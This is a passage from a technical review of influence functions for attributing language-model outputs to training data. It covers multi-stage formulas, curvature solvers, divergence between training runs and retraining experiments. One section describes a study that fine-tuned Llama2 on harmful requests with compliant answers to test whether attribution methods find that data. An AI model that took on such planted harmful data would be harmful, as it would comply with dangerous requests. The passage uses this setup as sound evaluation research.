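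The multi-stage influence function needs only the base model and the fine-tuned model, not the checkpoints in between. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for two kinds of fine-tuning. In the simpler kind, the pretrained layers stay frozen and only new output layers are trained. A pretraining example then affects a prediction directly, through the frozen layers, and indirectly, by changing which output layers best fit the frozen ones. Applying the classical derivation once to each stage gives both effects.

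It breaks down when fine-tuning updates all the layers. If the fine-tuning loss is strongly convex, every starting point leads to the same minimum, so the pretraining data have no influence. Neural networks have many minima, and Chen, Si and colleagues assume that fine-tuning finds one near its starting point. To express this assumption in their analysis, they add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for distance from the pretrained parameters, though the model is trained without it.

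They checked the scores by removing single pretraining images and repeating both stages. With frozen layers, predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 on small photographs and 0.47 on handwritten digits. With all layers updated, the correlation on the photographs was 0.40. Replacing every Hessian with the identity matrix reduced the correlation on the digits from 0.47 to 0.17, further evidence against dropping the curvature. When they tripled both the fine-tuning data and the number of steps, the average size of the pretraining scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15, as expected if longer fine-tuning erases more of the starting parameters' effect.

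Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, brought the method to language models in which fine-tuning updates every parameter. Write L_pt for the average pretraining loss and L_ft for the average fine-tuning loss. They assume that θ_0 minimises L_pt, and that the final parameters minimise

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_0‖²

where α is a small positive constant. At the minimum, the gradient of this objective is zero:

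∇L_ft(θ_T) + α(θ_T − θ_0) = 0

Now give a pretraining document z a small extra weight ε. Both θ_0 and θ_T move, and differentiating the condition gives (H_ft + αI) dθ_T/dε = α dθ_0/dε. The change in θ_0 is the classical influence function for the pretraining loss, so

**dθ_T/dε = −α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_0)**

Multiplying by the gradient of the output at θ_T gives the score. Bao and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so their positive scores mark helpful documents when the output is a loss. They also drop the factor α, because it is the same for every document and so does not affect the ranking. But without α, the size of the score is not meaningful. We can use the score to rank the encyclopedia article against other pretraining documents, but not to tell whether that article or the news article contributed more to the statement about Cardiff.

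The formula uses the document's gradient from the base model, so it still works if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier. An ordinary influence function would need the fine-tuned model's pretraining loss, which is undefined without the original output layer.

### What the closeness assumption implies

The matrix α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ corresponds to S_2 in SOURCE. In a direction with curvature h, it keeps a share α/(h + α) of any change to θ_0, while fine-tuning by gradient descent keeps (1 − ηh)^T. Both shares are close to 1 in flat directions and close to 0 in steep ones, but they fall at different rates at intermediate curvatures. The table compares them for T = 50 steps of size η = 0.1, with α = 1/(ηT) = 0.2. The last column gives the α that would make the two shares equal, which is h r^T/(1 − r^T) with r = 1 − ηh.

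| Curvature h | Share that survives 50 steps | Share with α = 0.2 | α that would be exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.195 |

No single α can match every direction, just as no single W could in the effective gradient. With α = 0.2, the formula overstates the influence of pretraining documents by a factor of about thirty along the steepest direction.

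Bao and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two published models. BLOOMZ-560m is BLOOM-560m fine-tuned on many tasks, and dolly-v2-3b is Pythia-2.8b fine-tuned to follow instructions. In both pairs, the distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the norm of the base weights. With α = 10⁻⁴, the penalty would add 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final training loss of 1.6132 and 0.0047 to dolly's 0.8209.

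These numbers show that the models stayed fairly close to their starting points and that the penalty is small. But the derivation requires the residual gradient of the fine-tuning loss to equal α(θ_0 − θ_T). For BLOOMZ, this gradient would have to point from the final parameters towards the base model and have a length of about 0.002. Bao and colleagues do not report the gradient, although measuring it would take only one pass over the fine-tuning data.

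### Curvature for two models

The formula contains two inverse Hessians. Bao and colleagues replace each Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which they approximate with EK-FAC. This method treats the network's weight matrices as independent of one another. Within each layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs, which reduces one enormous matrix to two small ones. It then uses measured gradients to correct the curvature along each direction given by the small matrices. Bao and colleagues fit one set of these matrices to the base model on pretraining data and another to the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning data. They absorb the constant α into the damping of the second set.

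To test EK-FAC by itself, they trained a transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in a single stage and compared EK-FAC's scores with those from a slower iterative solver. The rank correlation with the solver's scores was 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.22 for gradient similarity. The solver computes the same influence formula, so this test doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effects of retraining.

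Scoring every pretraining document would require about as much computation as an epoch of pretraining, so Bao and colleagues score only documents similar in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. This method misses documents that affected the answer but don't resemble the question.

### Tracing facts in BLOOMZ and dolly

Bao and colleagues mainly tested whether the multi-stage scores can identify sentences that state a given fact. They turned facts from a public dataset into questions, such as where a certain person was born, and used BLOOMZ-560m as the fine-tuned model. For each question, they used each method to rank the sentences that state the fact together with about 300 others, including 100 chosen by BM25 for shared words and 100 with the same answer.

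The multi-stage function outperformed BM25, gradient similarity, a comparison of internal activations and a single-stage influence function computed on BLOOMZ alone when the damping was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁴, the two influence functions and gradient similarity performed almost equally well. Since α is part of the damping, the best results came when the link to the base model was weakest. This may not harm a ranking, but it makes the result hard to interpret as support for the closeness assumption.

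As with the planted errors in XSum, finding a sentence that states a fact does not show that the sentence caused the model's answer. The test sentences were also only stand-ins for the pretraining data. Bao and colleagues confirmed that 96.81% of the answers appear as entries in the Wikipedia portion of BLOOM's training data, but an entry for Cardiff may not mention that it is the capital of Wales.

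Their accuracy figures bear more directly on the two questions about credit. When they asked for a missing word in an encyclopedia sentence, the correct word was among BLOOM's top three guesses 25.48% of the time and among BLOOMZ's 26.27% of the time. When they asked for the same facts as questions, the figures were 5.08% and 45.85%. Bao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added little knowledge but taught the model to use its knowledge in answers. If so, a correct answer depends on pretraining for the fact and on fine-tuning for the ability to answer. But some of the facts may also have appeared in the fine-tuning prompts, which the comparison can't rule out.

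In the case study, Bao and colleagues asked dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was the one about fortune cookies, which says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and probably came from Japanese immigrants to the United States. Bao and colleagues present this as a way for users to check an answer against a relevant source, and it works well for that purpose. The result is weak evidence that the article influenced the answer, because the article contradicts it and the similarity filter made an article on this topic likely to rank first before any score was computed. The article does mention Chinese restaurants, so it could have strengthened the association with China, but only training without the article would show whether it did.

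No implementation of SOURCE was available to compare with this method, so it is unknown whether two endpoints are enough or whether checkpoints from pretraining would improve the scores.

### Where the method still relies on convergence

The multi-stage function allows fine-tuning to end with a nonzero gradient, but only if the penalty's gradient would cancel it. The proof in the appendix unnecessarily sets ∇L_ft(θ_T) to zero while also requiring θ_T to minimise the penalised objective. Both can hold only if fine-tuning did not move the parameters. The final formula still holds because it follows from the penalised condition alone.

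The derivation makes no such allowance for the pretraining stage. It sets ∇L_pt(θ_0) to zero, although large language models often see each document only once and stop training well before a minimum. Bao and colleagues cite work on the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) to justify using the Gauss-Newton matrix at unconverged parameters. Applied to the base model, the PBRF describes how θ_0 would change if someone adjusted it to fit the encyclopedia article slightly better, and the multi-stage formula then carries that change through fine-tuning. Neither the PBRF nor the formula describes what the base model would have been without the article.

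The difference matters most for documents that had their effect early in pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates which data move a model towards its final pretrained parameters, and finds that literature matters more early in pretraining, while scientific and technical text matters more later. A gradient taken only at θ_0 does not show when a document had its effect.

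Exact differentiation, as in MAGIC, would avoid both convergence assumptions if it ran back through fine-tuning and then through pretraining. The compute required probably limits this to small models pretrained for the purpose. Researchers could also retrain models that small to check the multi-stage scores.

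## How far early stopping explains weak results on language models

Influence functions have failed several tests on language models, and early stopping is only one possible reason. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports one of the clearest failures. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b-Chat on a mixture of 20 harmful requests with compliant answers and up to 230 ordinary instructions. They then gave the model new harmful requests and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score for its answer was one of the 20. As a group, the harmful examples clearly caused the harmful answers, since the model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture.

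The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful example first, as a percentage. LiSSA approximates the product with the inverse Hessian by adding the first terms of a geometric series. DataInf inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the inverses. The method in the last column compares the model's internal activations at the end of each text and uses no gradients.

| Harmful examples | Random choice | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
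| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 80 | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 250 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

On Mistral-7B, the best influence method reached 21.2% in the hardest case, while activations reached 96.0%. The gap is smaller further down the ranking. Among the 20 examples ranked highest using activations, 51.3% were harmful on Llama2 and only 16.1% on Mistral, compared with 10% to 14% for the influence methods.

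In the last row, gradient similarity and LiSSA did far worse than chance. Random errors would not produce a figure as low as 0.1%, so a few benign examples probably ranked first for almost every harmful answer. In one published case, both methods trace instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. A dot product grows with the length of the gradient, so an example with an unusually long gradient can rank first for many answers. Unfinished training could leave some examples with long gradients, but unusual or difficult text could also have long gradients in a fully trained model.

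The same methods did well when the fine-tuning data were arithmetic problems built from ten templates, ranking a problem from the right template first at least 98% of the time on Llama2. When the data were sentences rewritten in ten ways, such as reversing the words or removing the vowels, the methods were right between 14% and 39% of the time. Problems from one template share most of their words, while the sentence tasks differ mainly in the operation. If the gradients depend mostly on shared wording, that would explain both results. Early stopping could explain them only if it made the scores much worse on one task than on the other.

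### What the convergence experiment varied

The paper proposes three causes for the weak results: error in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. To study convergence, the researchers computed scores at checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. Activation similarity worked well throughout. The influence methods remained inaccurate and unstable as training converged, and DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of gradient similarity.

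This experiment does not isolate the effect of convergence. A later checkpoint usually has a smaller residual gradient, but also different curvature, different gradients for every example and a different distance from the base model. If the residual gradient were the main problem, accuracy should have improved as training approached a minimum. It did not, which is evidence against early stopping as the main cause. This evidence is not decisive, because the researchers tracked the losses and not the residual gradient.

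Long training can also cause problems. The harmful mixtures were small and fine-tuning lasted up to 50 epochs, so the model may have nearly memorised the harmful answers. Their gradients, and so their scores, would then be close to zero, and more training would shrink them further.

A better experiment would keep the data and the solver fixed, vary the length of training, and compare the scores at each length with the results of retraining models for the same length. The test of SOURCE on linear models trained for three epochs comes much closer to this, but it cannot show how large the effect is in a language model.

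The evidence for the third cause is that fine-tuning Llama2 on benign data and fine-tuning it on harmful data each moved its parameters by about 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. The researchers conclude that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the output, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores. To show a mismatch, one would have to multiply the actual parameter change by that gradient and find that the result fails to predict the change in the output.

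The researchers also found that the parameters kept moving after the losses had levelled off. The parameters may have been drifting in directions that hardly affect the output, or training may not have settled, so the measurement cannot separate the second cause from the third.

### Curvature error

The first cause is the easiest to test, because one can apply a better solver to the same trained model. The 2024 paper gives a theoretical argument instead. If the Hessian has low rank, meaning the loss curves in only a few directions, then (H + λI)⁻¹ is supposedly close to I/λ. The Hessian would then make little difference, and gradient similarity would work almost as well.

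This is true in the flat directions, but the gradients may not lie there. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, every training example's gradient lies in the few curved directions. If the damping constant is 0.1 and a direction has curvature 10, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient in that direction by about 0.1, while I/λ multiplies it by 10. (The worked numbers in this section are original to this text.) The series in the paper's proof also requires the curvature to be smaller than the damping constant, which low rank does not guarantee.

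LiSSA and gradient similarity had nearly identical accuracy in many of the tests, which the researchers take as support for their argument. But they ran LiSSA for only 10 iterations. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed the more accurate solver ASTRA, LiSSA can need thousands of iterations, and public implementations start it from the test gradient. After 10 iterations, its scores may therefore still be close to those from gradient similarity. DataInf has a different error, because it averages the inverses of the examples' curvatures instead of inverting the average curvature. If two examples have curvatures of 0 and 2 in some direction and the damping constant is 0.1, the correct factor is 0.91, but averaging the inverses gives 5.24.

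ASTRA computes the vector x for which (G + λI)x equals the test gradient. It begins with the EK-FAC estimate and repeats the update

x ← x − α P⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − ∇f]

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, P is the damped EK-FAC approximation to it, and α is a step size. The bracket is the remaining error. Without P, α has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in flat directions very slow. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, each iteration can remove only about 0.01% of the error in the flat one. Multiplying by P⁻¹ enlarges the correction in flat directions and shrinks it in steep ones, so the error falls at a similar rate in both. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

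The comparison of ASTRA with EK-FAC used the same trained models and damping, so only the solver differed. Influence functions with ASTRA reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several models often raised this to 0.6. For an image classifier with convolutional layers, the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging, so part of the increase may come from the averaging. EK-FAC also makes simplifications for convolutional layers that it does not need for the linear layers of a language model, so its error may be smaller on language models.

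These results show that a poor solver can account for much of a low score even when the length of training stays the same. Most of the models had also trained close to convergence, so early stopping cannot explain why their scores stayed well below 1. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 to get retraining results for one language model, which may be why no one has made the same comparison with a seven-billion-parameter model.

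Sindlinger and colleagues ran a smaller test on a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They compared three versions of K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, that differ in how they compress the gradients. Two of the versions produced scores with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. The third version's correlation with the others was only 0.20 to 0.75, although its precision in the top ten was at most 6 percentage points below the best version's. The comparison used only 16 test pairs per grammatical pattern, but it suggests that a ranking of the whole dataset depends heavily on numerical details, even when the ten highest-ranked examples are about equally relevant.

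### Runs that move apart

Even with an accurate solver, influence scores describe only small parameter changes around one checkpoint. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence scores and concludes that four can be repaired. The fifth is that a small change in the data leads to a small and predictable change in the trained parameters.

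The influence function can be interpreted without assuming that the loss is convex or that θ_T, the parameters where training stopped, is a minimum. If the Hessian at θ_T is invertible, then for each small change ε in an example's weight, there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the original gradient at θ_T. The influence function gives the direction in which this point moves. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with training stopped at 2, extra weight on the 3 moves the point upward at a rate of +1, the same value as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). But a retrained model need not stop at this point, so the theorem does not establish that the score predicts the effect of retraining.

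Their main theorem limits how far two runs can move apart if they start at the same θ_0, use the same batches and differ only by the extra weight ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the final distance between the runs is at most

**C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))**

C limits how much the extra weight can change the gradient, and A limits how quickly the gradient changes from one point to another. The exponential appears because the differences compound. The extra weight pushes the runs slightly apart, so their gradients differ because they are at different points, and those gradients can push them further apart.

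This is an upper limit, and runs often stay much closer together. In the one-parameter run that starts at 5, with 50 steps of size 0.1, S is 5, C is 4 and the curvature gives A = 1. The bound is then more than 400,000ε, but the actual distance is 0.85ε, because the loss is convex and training moves both runs towards nearly the same minimum. Measurements are needed to determine whether neural networks behave this way.

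Schioppa and colleagues measured how quickly a modified training run diverges from the original, using an image classifier and BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They took a checkpoint partway through training and continued with extra weight on 16 training examples. In both networks, the distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially, at a faster rate at first and then at a slower one. In the slower phase for BERT, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of S, the sum of the learning rates over the training steps. At BERT's learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the distance would grow by a factor of e about every 770 to 3,300 steps.

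They then tested whether influence scores predict the effects of further training. They lowered the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and recorded how the loss on 16 test examples changed after each training step. For BERT, the correlation between scores and changes was high after a few steps, but it soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For the image classifier, it peaked at about 0.3 and declined more slowly. The correlation also faded more slowly when they fine-tuned BERT with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so the optimiser affects how long a score remains useful.

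Starting from a later BERT checkpoint produced the same pattern, though it would probably have helped if the fading came mainly from an unfinished run. The solver mattered more in one respect, because with the conjugate gradient method, a common way to multiply by the inverse Hessian, the correlations were around zero from the beginning. This method requires positive curvature in every direction, but the image classifier's most negative curvature was about −5. A related method without that requirement gave useful scores. A researcher who had tried only conjugate gradient might have concluded that influence functions do not work at all.

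Schioppa and colleagues infer that researchers should not evaluate influence functions by retraining from scratch, and that scores are valid only for a limited number of further training steps. Their own method for correcting a wrong prediction stays within this limit. They found the 50 training examples that most supported the prediction, changed their labels to the right answer for the test case, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. This worked much better than relabelling random examples on BERT, but it raised the success rate by only 2% on the image classifier.

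The inference about retraining is too strong. At a fixed number of steps, the bound is still proportional to ε, so the derivative through the whole run exists. Growing differences make this derivative larger and reduce the range of weights for which a straight line is accurate. MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when the training recipe was smooth enough. ASTRA scores also predicted retraining from scratch moderately well. The ASTRA test removed half the data and averaged over seeds, whereas Schioppa and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of one example and followed one run. Their effect was much smaller, so the growing differences could hide it more easily.

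### One model or a distribution of models

If small differences between runs can grow this much, the effect of an example on one run may be partly due to chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the result of training on a dataset as a probability distribution over final parameters, with the randomness coming from the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Removing an example from the dataset changes that distribution.

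From this point of view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining may reflect noise between runs, so it does not show that the scores are wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods can closely approximate the distribution across training runs that leave out the example. Noise between runs cannot explain the failure to find the 20 harmful examples, because that test compared the scores with labels on the training examples, not with retrained models.

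A training example can also change how much the outcomes vary between runs without much effect on their average. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing a different example moved the average much less but made the predictions vary far more. The LDS compares only averages, so it would miss most of the second example's effect.

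The distribution also gives two ways to derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. One is the long-training limit described earlier, in which the unrolled response approaches the influence function if the run settles at a local minimum. If the run instead settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the response should grow without limit because any small push can move the parameters far away.

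The other derivation assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, which is the long-run result of gradient descent with a certain kind of added noise. Reducing an example's weight by ε gives

p(θ) proportional to exp(−β [R(θ) − ε ℓ(z_t, θ)])

A larger β means less noise, and as β grows, nearly all the probability gathers at the global minima of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues look for a rule that slightly shifts each model drawn from the original distribution, so that the shifted models follow the new distribution as closely as possible. They prove that, in the limit of large β and for small ε, the best rules shift every model at a global minimum by the influence function computed at that minimum.

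The loss may have many global minima, but the theorem requires the example's loss to be the same at all of them. If the loss instead has two equally deep valleys and the example's loss is higher in the left one, reducing the example's weight makes the left valley slightly deeper than the right. With almost no noise, nearly all the probability then moves to the left valley, however small ε is. Shifting each model slightly cannot reproduce that move. Influence functions can therefore describe movement within a valley but not a change in which valley training reaches.

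Both derivations assume convergence instead of convexity, so neither covers a model fine-tuned for a few epochs. Averaging over seeds removes the noise from the order of the batches, but fine-tuning runs usually start from the same base model, and if they all stop early, their average still depends on that starting point. In the one-parameter example with random batches, the average response after ten steps is still −1.29, not the +1 that the influence function gives at the minimum.

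### Removing influential sentences and training again

Two studies from late 2026 trained small language models with and without selected data, so we can check the influence scores of ordinary training runs. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked which sentences, other than those containing the relevant construction, help a model learn a grammatical rule. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to define the output and computed influence scores with EK-FAC. They divided each score by a measure of the training gradient's length to keep a few long gradients from dominating the ranking.

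They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that did not contain the construction, and trained again. Each new run had the same initial parameters and data order as the original model. For comparison, they instead removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, sentences chosen by BM25 for shared words, or sentences that contained the construction. The last comparison was possible for only five phenomena. The table gives the accuracy for those five on sentence pairs not used for scoring.

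| Phenomenon | All data | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choice | Without sentences containing the construction | Without influential sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
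| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

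Dai and colleagues computed the scores at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came after 14 to 17 of the 40 epochs, when the learning rate was still about 60% of its initial value. The scores nevertheless identified sentences that mattered when they retrained the model. The median additional loss was about the same, at 12.4 points, when they compared the models after all 40 epochs. So influence scores can identify relevant data even if the run has not reached a minimum.

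The experiment supports the ranking only in broad terms. For two phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed just the top 20,000 sentences, which produced about 60% of the additional loss from removing 60,000. The top third of the selection therefore had more effect than the other two thirds. Dai and colleagues did not test whether a sentence's score predicts the size of that sentence's effect, and they interpret the scores as estimates of the PBRF. The largest losses also tended to occur where the original model was least accurate, possibly because its knowledge there was fragile.

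Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the training sentences that contain a given construction or fact. They trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. At the largest size, filtering out the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75.0% to 49.9%, but accuracy on sentences such as "There are few cars" fell only from 98.1% to 91.3%. Facts were harder to remove. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by only 3 to 4 points, so only 261 facts from Wikipedia and 52 from the other corpus met the condition that the unfiltered model got them right and the filtered model did not.

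For the "There are few cars" pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexive pronouns, and 35% for facts. With the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length to correct for long gradients, but this wrongly ranked very short fragments, such as a place and a date, highly for a single matching name.

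Low precision does not necessarily mean that a score is wrong. Many of the highest-ranked sentences without the construction were related to it, and a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues' results support this explanation, since removing influential sentences without a construction did more damage than removing the same number with it. However, removing sentences with the construction usually left many similar ones in the corpus, which could have made up for the loss. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, but for most phenomena in Dai and colleagues' study, removing the sentences BM25 chose had almost no effect on accuracy. A test that counts planted or labelled examples, like the ones for harmful requests and for Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), can therefore rank methods differently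 from a test that retrains the model.

Neither study measured how the scores depend on the initial parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed for each model size and gave both models in a pair the same initial parameters. Dai and colleagues used five sets of initial parameters, but only to repeat the experiment, and always retrained from the set that had produced the scores. They could use the same models to select sentences with scores from one set, remove them, and retrain from another set. If accuracy fell less than it did when retraining from the original set, the difference would show how much of the selection is specific to θ_0.

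Even that experiment would not test the correction Wu and colleagues propose. All the models in both studies started from random parameters, so they had no pretrained base model whose biases the correction could remove.
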